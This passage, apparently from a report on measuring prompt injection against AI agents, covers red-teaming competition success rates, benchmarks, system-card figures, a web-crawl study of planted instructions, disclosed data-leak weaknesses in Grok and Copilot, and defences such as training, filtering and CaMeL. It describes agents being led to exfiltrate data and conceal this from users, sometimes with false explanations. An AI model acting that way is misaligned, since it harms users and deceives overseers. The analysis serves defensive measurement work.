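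The prompt judge's criteria always included concealment, meaning that the agent's response to the user shows no sign of the planted text or the harmful action. Dziemian and colleagues added this requirement because users mostly see only the final response, and the logs that could reveal a manipulation are too long for most people to check. In some scenarios, the agent also had to give the user a false reason for its actions. In one published scoring guide, an agent that carries out the action but sounds uncertain about it gets only 4 to 6 points, so the attack counts as a failure.

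The concealment requirement applies to most scenarios. Both judges had to agree in 32 scenarios, while 7 used only the tool judge and 2 used only the prompt judge. A success in one of the 7 tool-judge scenarios shows that the agent took the harmful action, but not that it concealed it.

Concealment lowers the reported rates considerably. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the tool judge passed about 16 percent of attempts, and about 53 percent of those also satisfied the prompt judge:

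$0.16 \times 0.53 \approx 0.085$

This is the 8.5 percent that Dziemian and colleagues report for that model, the highest rate in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate, 0.5 percent, and only 23.7 percent of its harmful actions passed both judges. Dividing 0.5 percent by 23.7 percent suggests that it carried out the targeted action in roughly 2 percent of attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 by the stricter count and about 8 times as vulnerable by the looser one. The looser count is more relevant to leaks, because a contact list that an agent sends out has leaked even if the agent then admits sending it.

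Attacks succeeded at least sometimes against all 13 models. Among Anthropic's models, the more capable ones resisted better, with success rates of 1.0 percent against Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3 percent against Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Across all the models, the link between capability and attack success was weak and could easily be chance ($r = -0.31$, $p = 0.3$). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both answered about 85 percent of a set of hard science questions correctly, but attacks succeeded 8.5 percent of the time against Gemini and 4.8 percent against Kimi. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, the American institute that took part, concludes that such comparisons can help people choose a model for an agent, because general ability is not a reliable guide.

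The overall success rate also varied by type of agent, from 4.82 percent for tool use to 3.13 percent for operating a screen and 2.51 percent for coding. The pattern differed by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro was most vulnerable when operating a screen, with a rate of 16.2 percent.

### Choosing the denominator

The same 8,648 successes give very different rates:

| Divided by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
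| All attempts | 8,648 / 271,588 | 3.2% |
| Submissions | 8,648 / 67,634 | 12.8% |

Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate from all attempts. The rate for submitted attempts is four times as high because participants had already seen the agent's response and mostly submitted what looked promising. It therefore reflects how well participants could recognise a success more than how easily an agent can be manipulated. The rate for all attempts may be slightly too low, because nobody judged the attempts that participants chose not to submit, and a few of those may have worked.

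Removing duplicates also changes what the rate measures. If someone sends the same hostile email to a thousand people, it would count once for each model and scenario under the competition's rule, while a company counting incidents might count it a thousand times.

A third option is to count the scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35.1 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Only 0.5 percent of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded in the same competition, but someone defending against a persistent attacker will probably care more about the share of scenarios. That share rises as attackers make more attempts, so it means little unless the number of attempts is reported with it.

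### From one attempt to a hundred

A rate of 0.5 percent sounds small, but an agent may read thousands of outside texts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$1 - (1 - p)^n$

With $p = 0.005$ and $n = 100$, this gives $1 - 0.995^{100} \approx 0.39$, or about 39 percent.

The formula is useful for showing that small rates add up, but real attempts are rarely independent. Some situations are much easier to exploit than others. In 24 of the 37 scenarios, nobody broke Opus 4.5 at all, so another hundred attempts there might well achieve nothing. If $p$ varies between situations and has the average $\bar{p}$, then for repeated attempts on one situation

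$1 - \mathrm{E}[(1-p)^n] \leq 1 - (1-\bar{p})^n$

In the extreme case, an attack always works in one situation out of 200 and never in the others. The average success rate is still 0.5 percent, but making a hundred attempts in a randomly chosen situation is no more likely to produce a success than making one.

VentureBeat reports figures from the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the document in which the developer describes its tests of the model. A single attack on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 percent of cases. If every attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance of success, attackers would have reached that level by the eighth try and nearly 100 percent by the 200th. Some cases must therefore have been far more resistant than the average suggests.

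An attacker who can see what went wrong improves the next attempt, so the chance of success may rise with each attempt. Attackers can also reuse texts that work. Dziemian and colleagues found one family of 63 nearly identical texts, all from a single participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. When they reran each successful attack on the model it had originally worked against, at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models. Someone who already has a working text therefore has a much higher chance of success than 0.5 percent. If a hundred agents built on the same model read that text, it may succeed against most of them at once.

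The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity. Dziemian and colleagues give a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.68 to 4.96 percent for tool use, which is probably too narrow because so few people produced most of the data.

### What the Arena's upper bound covers

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates "an upper bound on single-turn agent vulnerability" and warn against treating them as real-world attack frequencies. Participants could read the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew the exact tool call they had to cause, whereas a stranger emailing someone's assistant usually knows neither. The organisers also asked developers to turn off the filters normally used with some of the models.

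The term "upper bound" fits participants' access but not their skill, because the rates average beginners' attempts with experts', and an expert alone might do much better. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning turned off, which may have made them easier to fool. When successful attacks were later rerun on Kimi K2, they worked in 35 percent of cases without reasoning and 30 percent with it. The study also covers only single-turn attacks, which leaves out attackers who adapt to an agent's replies over a longer exchange. It is safer to read the rates as results under conditions that favour the attacker than as a maximum.

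Estimating how often manipulation succeeds in real use also requires knowing how often agents encounter hostile text. Competitions can't measure this because every attempt in them is hostile. Trials that give agents text already found on the web come closer to measuring it.

### Older benchmarks and their successors

For a long time, most published rates came from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, which sorts its attacks by the type of harm. Both date from 2024, and neither covers coding agents, agents that operate a screen, or concealment. Choi and colleagues found a near-zero success rate for AgentDojo's standard attacks, which suggests that the benchmarks' age is a bigger weakness than these gaps. Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks have easily beaten defences whose reported attack success rate was zero.

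Researchers still run experiments in AgentDojo's simulated software, as *PIPETTE* and *DEFENSE COMPOSER* do, but they increasingly supply their own attacks. Newer benchmarks try to avoid a fixed list of tests. *MetaPI* (2026) constructs injection tests from benchmarks for ordinary agent work, AgentDyn is open-ended, and AutoDojo generates its tests. Gray Swan plans to repeat its competition with new scenarios and models, aiming for quarterly updates. CAISI explains that real attackers keep looking for new methods and adjust them to each target, so a fixed test soon measures only resistance to old attacks.

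According to *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, most benchmarks also neglect context-dependent tasks, in which the agent has to decide what to do based on what it reads. For example, if a safeguard hid every incoming email from the model, the email assistant could still send a named colleague a message worded by the user, but it could not pay an invoice that arrived this morning.

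Safeguards that cut the agent off from its surroundings therefore score well on a benchmark made up of requests like the first one, because they block the attacks with no apparent loss of usefulness. The survey introduces AgentPI, a benchmark with five kinds of context-dependent task, and reports that many defences that looked effective on older tests did not remain effective in these more realistic settings. None of the eight defences it tested was trustworthy, useful and fast at the same time.

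*ARGUS* (2026) describes a similar benchmark, AgentLure. Its user requests leave out details so that the agent has to look them up before it can act. The benchmark has ten such tasks for each of four settings. Four hired contributors who use agents for more than 20 hours a week wrote the tasks and the attacks on them.

Context-dependent tasks are also harder to judge. Any payment is suspicious if the user's request didn't call for one, but if it did, the attacker may need to change only the account number, and a judge has to know which record should have supplied that number. Testers who leave out such tasks avoid this difficulty but miss many of the cases that a reviewer will find hardest.

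### Figures that developers publish

Developers usually publish their own attack success rates in system cards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) appeared on 9 November, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), section 5.2 of the card for the two Claude models is devoted to prompt injection. The figures below are for earlier models and can't be applied to these models or to Google's Gemini 4, because success rates can differ greatly from one version to the next. In Dziemian and colleagues' rerun, for instance, the same attacks succeeded 45 percent of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 percent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro.

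The earlier figures do show how to read a system card. For GPT-5.6 Sol, NeuralTrust quotes robustness scores from June 2026 of 0.910 for function calls and 1.000 for connectors to other services. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports an average from an August update. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) gives OpenAI's October result for GPT-6 Sol. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The table converts robustness scores into failure rates, assuming that a score is the share of attacks the model resisted.

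| Model | Date (2026) | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% by the 200th |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | Function calls | 9.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June | Connectors | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | Average of indirect attacks | 3.77% |
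| GPT-6 Sol | October | Indirect attacks | 2.87% |

The last column should not be used to rank the models. Opus 4.6 would come both first and last, depending on the row, and GPT-5.6 Sol has three rates. On coding, the older Opus 4.6 would rank above Fable 5, but a change in the attacks could explain that as well as a change in the model. A developer that improves its attacking program can report a worse figure even if its new model is more resistant to attack.

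Even the two OpenAI averages are hard to compare. The fall from 3.77 to 2.87 percent is an improvement only if OpenAI used the same attacks, simulated software and judges both times. For at least the direct attacks in the August tests, OpenAI used GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find successful attacks. As TechRepublic notes, the percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a real product.

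Comparisons within one test are much more reliable than comparisons across tests. According to Digital Applied, the card that lists 0.41 percent for Fable 5 also lists 2.09 percent for Opus 4.8, which is good evidence of progress if both models faced the same attacks. An outside tester can run the same test on models from different companies. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 got the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark run by Gray Swan.

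Even then, the ranking depends on which attacks the testers choose. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all the models. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been by far the worst model in the competition, but in the rerun it did better than Qwen3 VL and Nova 1 Premier, on which 53 and 51 percent of the attacks worked. The rerun included 344 attacks that had originally worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5. Those 44 were unusually effective, working on the other models between 44 and 81 percent of the time. Including more attacks like them would have produced higher rates for every model.

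A company choosing a model for its email assistant would learn more from its own small test than from the table. It could give each candidate the same mailbox, tools and hostile emails, leave its usual safeguards on, and run every case several times. For each run, it could record separately whether the model completed the user's task, whether the attacker's goal was achieved, and whether the model made any other unauthorised calls.

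## Counting cases on the web and in products

An attack success rate measures how often attacks work once hostile text has reached an agent. To learn how often such text reaches agents outside tests, researchers have searched public web pages, AI companies have described the attempts they see, and security firms have published weaknesses in particular products. These sources give a fair idea of what people are trying, but much less of how often it works.

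### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, estimated how common planted instructions are on the public web. Their main source was Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They processed 1.2 billion URLs on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the archive's October 2025 edition.

They worked in three steps:

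1. They collected known injection phrases from research papers and industry reports, then varied the wording to get 3,963 search phrases.
2. They searched every page for all of these phrases and found 27,860 matches. Censys and Shodan, two search engines for servers connected to the internet, supplied another 3,346, for a total of 31,206.
3. Two reviewers sorted the matches, labelling similar ones as a group. They kept a match if the text worked as an instruction to an automated system, and dropped it if the page only quoted or discussed such an instruction. This left 15,387 instances, about half.

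The third step, validation, matters because much of the text that looks like prompt injection comes from tutorials and news articles about it. In Common Crawl, a plain keyword count would have given 20,350 pages on 999 hosts. Validation cut this to 9,676 pages on 285 hosts.

The reviewers checked some matches less closely than others. They accepted every match found in a response header, which is information that a server sends ahead of the page and that browsers don't display. Headers account for 7,887 of the instances, just over half. Accepting these matches was probably right, because people don't publish tutorials in headers. The reviewers also checked samples of each other's work and discussed their disagreements, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed.

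The prevalence in Common Crawl is

$\frac{9{,}676}{1.2 \times 10^9} \approx 8.1 \times 10^{-6}$

or about 8 pages per million URLs. The same calculation for hosts gives about 11 per million. The instances from Censys and Shodan can't go into either figure, because the researchers retrieved only responses that already matched a search phrase and so have no total to divide by.

A few people's decisions have a large effect on these numbers. Khodayari and colleagues grouped the instances into 363 templates, 54 of which account for 95 percent of the total. One template appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, while another appears on 1,018 hosts, half of those in the full set. If the operator of one large site removed a line from its page design, the page count could fall by hundreds even if nobody else changed anything.

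The count also measures how much planted text was online, not how many new attempts people made. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had a copy of from a year earlier, 65.8 percent already contained an injection then. Adding up the results of monthly searches would therefore count most instances many times.

### Who placed the text, and why

Site operators placed 80.6 percent of the instances in Common Crawl on their own sites. Another 17.6 percent came from people who supply content to a platform, for example by posting a job advertisement. Only 1.8 percent, or 220 instances, came from users writing in places such as comment sections and forums. Strangers who plant text on somebody else's website are therefore the rarest source in this data, but a site's operator is also an outsider to the agent's user.

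The next table covers the full set of 15,387 instances and gives the purposes that the researchers inferred from the text:

| Apparent purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or degrade the AI system's output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted content | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
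| Extract data | 13 | 10 |

The counts in the table add up to 20,249 because a text with several purposes is counted once for each. Khodayari and colleagues classify disruption as offensive, but one of their examples of content protection, a defensive purpose, tells AI systems to produce random output and sets terms for anyone who trains a model on the site. The share of instances with a defensive purpose is between 27 percent, if every bot check also protects content, and 47 percent, if none does.

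Attempts at data theft are very rare. Of the 13 instances, nine are requests for the system prompt and four are requests for secrets such as passwords to other services. Most of the text seems to be aimed at crawlers, which collect pages in bulk and usually have no private data to steal.

### Which of these are manipulation attempts

The reviewers' rule that the text must work as an instruction to an automated system is close to the broadest definition of prompt injection, which covers any data containing a prompt. All 15,387 instances meet that definition. Other definitions, including those of Liu, Wen and Siu and their colleagues, require a change in the agent's behaviour, so under them a page by itself is never an injection. A count of pages can't show how many of these texts would qualify, because it doesn't record what any agent did after reading them.

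For Damianakis and Psounis, the author has to aim at making the model depart from its instructions. Nearly all the instances qualify, since about 99 percent tell the model to abandon its current task. The definition by Zhang and colleagues divides them, because it asks whether the author has authority over the decision that the text tries to influence:

| What the text tries to do | Who has authority over it | Manipulation attempt under this definition? |
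|---|---|---|
| Stop AI companies from training on the page | Arguably the site's owner | Not if it does nothing else |
| Make a visiting AI system produce nonsense | The system's user or operator | Yes |
| Make an AI-written job application reveal itself | The employer may ban AI, but the applicant decides what the application contains | Probably |
| Get an AI system to rank a candidate first | The recruiter | Yes |

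The first row is the hardest to settle. Website owners have long used robots.txt files to tell crawlers which pages to leave alone, and few people would call that manipulation. A planted instruction with the same purpose differs mainly in method, because it is meant to take control of the model rather than give its operator a rule to follow. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the method makes no difference if the owner is entitled to decide the matter.

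An injection can harm the user even when the page owner has a sympathetic motive. If someone asks an agent to summarise a page and gets random numbers, the summary is useless whether the owner wanted to deter crawlers or play a prank.

### Whether models follow the text

Khodayari and colleagues picked 100 distinct texts at random from those they had found, took one page containing each, and asked 13 models to summarise the pages. Each model received every page in four formats, for a total of $100 \times 13 \times 4 = 5{,}200$ runs. The researchers read each response to see whether the model had followed the planted instruction.

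It had done so in 81 runs, or 1.6 percent. The format made a large difference:

| What the model received | Followed the instruction | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text with the page's code removed | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| The page's HTML code | 1.1% | 20.3% |
| A structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| The full server response, including headers | 0.2% | 25.8% |

The researchers' explanation is that page code often shows when a passage is hidden from human readers, and plain text removes this clue. But the two longest formats were also too long for some models to read, so part of the models' apparent resistance was a failure to read the input. Leaving out all 654 runs that ended in an error raises the overall rate only slightly, to 1.8 percent.

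Small models followed the instruction in 4.2 percent of runs and large open models in 1.2 percent. The rate was 0.6 percent both for medium-sized models and for the two closed models, one of which was GPT-5.4. Small models reading plain text had the highest rate, 8 percent.

Even these figures may be too low for plain text. Converting a page to plain text leaves out its response headers, so an instruction placed there would never have reached the model. The paper doesn't report how many of the 100 texts remained after the conversion, and any run where the text was missing is counted as one where the model resisted it.

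Models pointed out the injection in 838 runs, about 16 percent. In six cases, a model recognised the instruction and followed it anyway, for example by switching to another language, so a reviewer who finds a warning in an agent's answer still has to check what the agent did.

Multiplying the two main results, eight pages per million and a compliance rate of 1.6 percent, doesn't reliably estimate how often agents obey injected instructions. The product is about one obeyed instruction for every eight million pages read, but the tests counted each distinct text once, however many pages carry it, and agents don't visit pages at random. Injections were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites and more common on job and shopping sites, where people may well send an agent. The models in the test also had no tools, so the results show how often a summary changed, not how often an agent would have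 sent or bought something.

### What a keyword search misses

Khodayari and colleagues describe their count as a lower bound. Their search could miss text that is disguised, in a language other than English, inside an image, or worded in a way not previously recorded. It also couldn't find pages that require a login, or text that a site shows only to AI agents. Emails and private documents don't appear in a web archive, although they are the main way an injection would reach the example email assistant from earlier sections.

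The search phrases also affect what the instances have in common. About 99 percent of the instances try to replace the model's task, which is unsurprising because many of the phrases are variations on a command to disregard earlier instructions. The data would not include attackers who never use such a command, so the study can't show how many there are.

OpenAI described attempts of this kind in its March 2026 guidance on designing agents. It wrote that the most effective real-world injections increasingly resemble social engineering, which means deceiving someone into cooperating. Its example is an email, reported by outside researchers in 2025, that reads like a colleague's routine follow-up about a reorganisation. The email was written to make ChatGPT find an employee's name and address in the mailbox and submit them to an outside service. In testing, it worked 50 percent of the time.

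That figure comes from one email combined with one request. The user in the test had asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails in depth and check every source that might have information about a process for new employees, a broad request that closely matched the email's subject. OpenAI doesn't say how many tests it ran. The researchers presumably reported this email because it worked, whereas the web study drew its 100 texts at random from whatever people had left online. The 50 percent and the 1.6 percent are therefore both plausible, but neither can be used to estimate the other.

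According to OpenAI, filters meant to separate malicious text from ordinary text don't usually catch such messages. The filter would have to detect a lie, often without the information needed to check it.

The company's account also differs from the web study on what attackers want. OpenAI says the attacks it sees against ChatGPT most often try to get secret information out of a conversation and send it to a third party, which was the purpose of fewer than one in a thousand instances on the web. Two things partly explain the difference: ChatGPT holds its users' private data, which most crawlers don't, and people who report attacks to OpenAI have good reason to concentrate on serious ones. OpenAI adds that most of the attacks it knows about fail because the model refuses, but it gives no numbers.

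### Google's 32 percent

Google published its own search of Common Crawl, *AI threats in the wild*, in April 2026. The search also began with common phrases. Gemini, Google's language model, then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it fit the page's subject. Finally, people reviewed the results.

Most of what Google found falls into six groups: pranks, guidance for AI summaries, attempts to promote a business, attempts to keep AI systems away, data theft and destruction. Google labels only the last two malicious and considers some of the others benign, such as an instruction asking AI summaries to add relevant context for readers. The data theft cases were few and unsophisticated, and the one example Google shows was a website author's experiment. Google saw no significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

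Google repeated the search on several editions of the archive and found a relative increase of 32 percent in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. It interprets this as a sign that attackers are becoming more interested.

The rise may be real, but the 32 percent figure is hard to interpret without the underlying counts, because an increase from 25 cases to 33 would give the same percentage as one from 25,000 to 33,000. Google says each edition of the archive has 2 to 3 billion pages but doesn't say whether it corrected for size. An edition of 3 billion pages would contain 50 percent more cases than one of 2 billion even if nothing had changed on the web. A few templates produced most of the instances in the study by Khodayari and colleagues, so one operator with many pages could also account for much of a rise over three months.

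The two studies can't be combined to show a trend either. Google's malicious category leaves out promotion, which Khodayari and colleagues class as offensive, and Google gives no prevalence figure to compare with theirs. Neither study includes data from after February 2026, so they can't be used to describe the web that today's agents read.

### Weaknesses disclosed in July and August 2026

Disclosures by security researchers cover the private products that a web search can't reach. Two cases from August 2026 involved assistants with access to personal data:

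| Product | Data at risk | Outcome in the researchers' tests | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok (xAI) | Name, approximate location, subscription tier and the current conversation | The data reached an outside server after the user asked for a summary of a web page | Told on 3 June. The researchers could still reproduce the leak on 19 August |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | Inbox, calendar and cloud storage | One click on a link exposed the data. Text on a web page could also leave lasting instructions in Copilot's memory | Told in December 2025. Partial fix in February, full fix on 18 August |

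The security firm Adversa AI found the Grok weakness. According to The AI Downside's *Grok Can Leak Your Chat History to a Web Page* (2026), the attack worked in roughly 40 percent of about 20 attempts, and xAI had issued no patch or public advisory by late August. Eight successes in 20 independent attempts would be compatible with a true rate of about 20 to 60 percent. Gridinsoft's *Grok Cryptographic Context Injection Could Leak Chat History* describes this as a controlled demonstration, not a confirmed mass breach.

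Another security firm, Varonis, found the Copilot weakness. Notebookcheck reports which data was at risk, and Fame Systems says it is unclear how many users were affected. The two outcomes in the table also belong in different categories. The memory case is indirect injection, because Copilot read an outsider's web page. In the link case, the user clicked a link that made Copilot run an outsider's prompt, so the prompt arrived as if the user had entered it. As with pasted text, who wrote the prompt is a better guide to its category than how it arrived.

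Accounts differ even on basic facts. The United Nations University (UNU) writes that the weakness affected only the consumer version of Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, names both the consumer and the business versions. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes an attack from the same week that extracted a password from a user's inbox through the business version. UNU also mentions a related issue in that version, so these accounts may be mixing two weaknesses, and someone counting from the headlines could record either one case or two.

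The database's entry on Grok has a similar problem. OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026) describes the use of Grok as directly linked to harm and lists passwords among the stolen data. The accounts of Adversa's test don't mention passwords, which suggests that this detail in the entry's AI-generated summary came from the Copilot case. Counting such entries as incidents would treat a laboratory demonstration as harm to real users.

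Some other disclosures that summer fit indirect injection less well. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes four pieces of research published within about ten days in July. In one of them, another browser extension could make Anthropic's Claude for Chrome read a user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The data at risk is the same as in the Copilot case, but the attacker needs software on the user's machine rather than a text for the agent to read. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reports a weakness that started with a phishing link and let an attacker create malicious agents. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* covers a demonstration in which coding agents followed outside documentation and installed code inside company networks. This is a case of indirect injection, and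 it alters the system whether or not any data leaves it.

### Evidence of criminal use

All the product cases above are researchers' demonstrations, as EchoLeak was in 2025. Evidence about criminals is more limited and mostly concerns what they have prepared or tried.

The clearest examples are on websites. *Fooling AI Agents*, by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, documents injections found in real use in early 2026. One was hidden text on a scam page, meant to persuade an AI system that reviews advertisements to approve the page. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found sites with hidden text designed to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. Hackread's *Hackers Use Hidden Website Instructions in New Attacks on AI Assistants* reports that Forcepoint, another security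 firm, found similar cases on live websites.

In cases like these, the text is good evidence of intent, since an honest site owner has no reason to hide a payment instruction. To establish that an agent actually paid, an investigator would need the agent's log or a payment traceable to the page.

Criminals have also started to sell injection tools. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes advertisements on closed forums for programs that produce emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing injections, at prices from about $150 a month. Proofpoint calls the methods experimental and doubts that agents would process one of the sample files as its makers intended. An advertisement shows that a seller expects customers, but sellers on such forums have an incentive to exaggerate what their products can do.

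*Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, 2026) quotes Proofpoint researcher Yaniv Miron, who says that the vast majority of reporting on prompt injection still comes from research and speculation rather than observed exploitation. Proofpoint's explanation is that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people still works so well. This was the situation at the end of July 2026, and more people have since given agents access to their mail and money.

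Successful thefts could be more common than the few known cases suggest. A user won't know to report a manipulation that the agent conceals, and a company that finds one in its logs may not publish it. The lack of confirmed victims is some evidence against large, obvious campaigns, which would probably have produced complaints, but only weak evidence against small, targeted ones.

### Why disclosures cannot yield a rate

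A disclosure reports that a weakness existed, but not how many times attackers tried to exploit it in real use or how many times they succeeded. The weakness might have led to no thefts or to thousands, and outsiders don't know how many sessions it could have affected.

The number of disclosures also depends heavily on how much testing researchers do. If twice as many firms test Copilot this year, they will probably find more weaknesses, even if Microsoft has made it safer. Monthly counts also depend on when findings are published. Varonis reported the Copilot weakness in December 2025 and Adversa reported the Grok one in June 2026, but both became public in the same week of August, so they would appear as a cluster in a chart of disclosures by month.

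Comparing vendors this way would be no more reliable. A company that pays researchers for reports and publishes every fix will have a longer list than one that fixes problems quietly. A product with few users may have no entries because nobody has examined it.

Companies that run agents are better placed to estimate a rate for their own products because they have the sessions. They could draw sessions at random and have reviewers read the tool results as well as the answers, but the sample would have to be very large. At the prevalence found in Common Crawl, 100,000 randomly chosen pages would contain fewer than one instance on average. A more practical design would be to review a large share of the sessions that a detector has flagged and a smaller random share of the rest, then weight the two groups by their true sizes. Reviewing the second group takes a lot of work and will mostly find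 nothing, but only that group could reveal attempts like the email reported to OpenAI, which a filter would probably have let through.

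## Judging what a safeguard rules out

Planted text does harm only if it reaches the model, the model acts on it, and the application carries out the result. Safeguards differ in which of these conditions they remove:

| Safeguard | What it tries to prevent | In the email session |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model follows the planted text | The assistant reads the stranger's passage and summarises the email anyway |
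| Filter | The model reads the planted text | Software deletes the passage before the assistant sees the email |
| Data tracking | Outside text determines how the agent uses its tools | The application knows that a stranger wrote the passage and refuses to send the contact list because of it |
| Exit check | The harmful action takes effect | The application inspects the outgoing message and stops it |

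Training and filters rely on a model's judgement of the text, so they can make manipulation rarer but can't rule it out. Data tracking and exit checks can apply fixed rules, which hold however the attacker words the text, but only for the actions they cover.

### Training the model to decline

Developers can train a model on examples of planted instructions until it mostly ignores them. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, do this in four steps:

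1. They take an ordinary exercise, made up of an instruction and some data, and record how the original model answers it.
2. They insert an unrelated instruction into the data. A program tries up to 240 versions and keeps the one that misleads the current model most.
3. They train the model to prefer the recorded answer to one that follows the inserted instruction.
4. They repeat this with the improved model, so the attacks get harder as training goes on.

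The aim is a model for which

$\pi_{\text{ideal}}(y \mid x_{\text{injected}}) = \pi_{\text{original}}(y \mid x_{\text{clean}})$

where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model gives the answer $y$ to the input $x$. In words, the ideal model answers a contaminated input exactly as the original model answers the clean one. An earlier method, Meta-SecAlign, instead kept the model close to the original model's behaviour on contaminated inputs. Since the original model often obeyed planted instructions, this preserved some of the weakness.

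Chen and colleagues applied their method to Qwen3.6-27B, a model with public weights. An attacker with 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task succeeded in 8.8 percent of cases, compared with 78.8 percent against Meta-SecAlign. The model did about as well as before on nine tests of ordinary usefulness. This is a large improvement, but a persistent attacker can still succeed.

Chen and colleagues assume that the application tells the model which text to trust, and they exclude cases where the user wants the model to follow instructions in the data. Their experiment therefore doesn't show how the model would treat a to-do list or a project's AGENTS file.

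OpenAI uses a similar cycle for its browser agent. According to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the company trains one model to find attacks and then trains the agent on those that work.

### Defences that learn what attacks look like

A model can do well on known attacks without having learned to recognise a manipulation attempt. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (January 2026), Li, Yu and colleagues tested two older training methods, StruQ and SecAlign, on harmless text, changing one superficial feature at a time.

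The clearest result is that StruQ training made Llama 3 refuse most questions that came second in a prompt. When given two unrelated general-knowledge questions, the original model refused the second 4 percent of the time. After training, it refused the first 6 percent of the time and the second 90 percent, and its accuracy on the second fell from 62 to 5 percent. Attacks in the training data often come late in the prompt, so the model had apparently learned to refuse whatever comes last.

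Adding a single word that is common in attack data similarly raised false refusals, by up to 50 percent, while adding comparable technical terms did not. Accuracy fell by up to 40 percent on subjects missing from the training data.

Li and colleagues used small models that are now old, so the figures don't apply to current products. But the finding fits the view of Ye and colleagues that defences mostly recognise familiar patterns. It also shows that a test should include both harmless text that resembles an attack and attacks that don't resemble the training examples.

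### Filtering the text

A filter examines outside text before the agent reads it. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) describes one that works sentence by sentence:

1. The filter receives the user's request and the document that the agent has fetched.
2. It labels each sentence of the document as benign or malicious.
3. It deletes the sentences it considers malicious and leaves the rest in order.
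4. The agent reads what remains.

A filter that takes the user's request into account improves on one that judges the text alone, which can't avoid mistakes. Suppose an email contains a request to send the latest price list to a certain address. If a customer wrote it and the user has told the assistant to answer customers, the request is legitimate. If a competitor wrote it and the user asked only for a summary, the same sentence may be an attempt to obtain the list. A filter given only the sentence must block it equally often in both cases. Fei and colleagues proved the same for perfectly forged records. Making the filter stricter stops more competitors but also blocks more customers.

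Access to the user's request helps the filter distinguish the two sessions when the requests differ. If the requests were the same, the filter would also need information about who wrote the email and what that person was entitled to ask for.

Even filters that receive the user's request make mistakes. In an example from *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025), a user asked an agent to add the ingredients of a cookie recipe to a grocery list, and the filter deleted harmless text from the recipe document. The filter probably made this error because recipes consist largely of commands. The agent can't tell that anything is missing, so a reviewer needs the original document as well as the filtered one.

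*Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) warns that planted text can also manipulate a language model used to filter it. A list of forbidden phrases avoids this problem, but David C advises against relying on one because attackers can reword a text in endless ways. Dongol notes that adaptive testing has defeated twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan before reading

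CaMeL, a design from 2025, assumes that some planted text will fool a model and limits what can happen as a result. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explain how it works. Suppose a user asks the email assistant to find a new supplier's address in today's mail and send the supplier a price list.

1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program that searches the mail, extracts the address and sends the list there.
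2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It stores the emails in a variable that the planning model never sees.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the emails and extracts the address.
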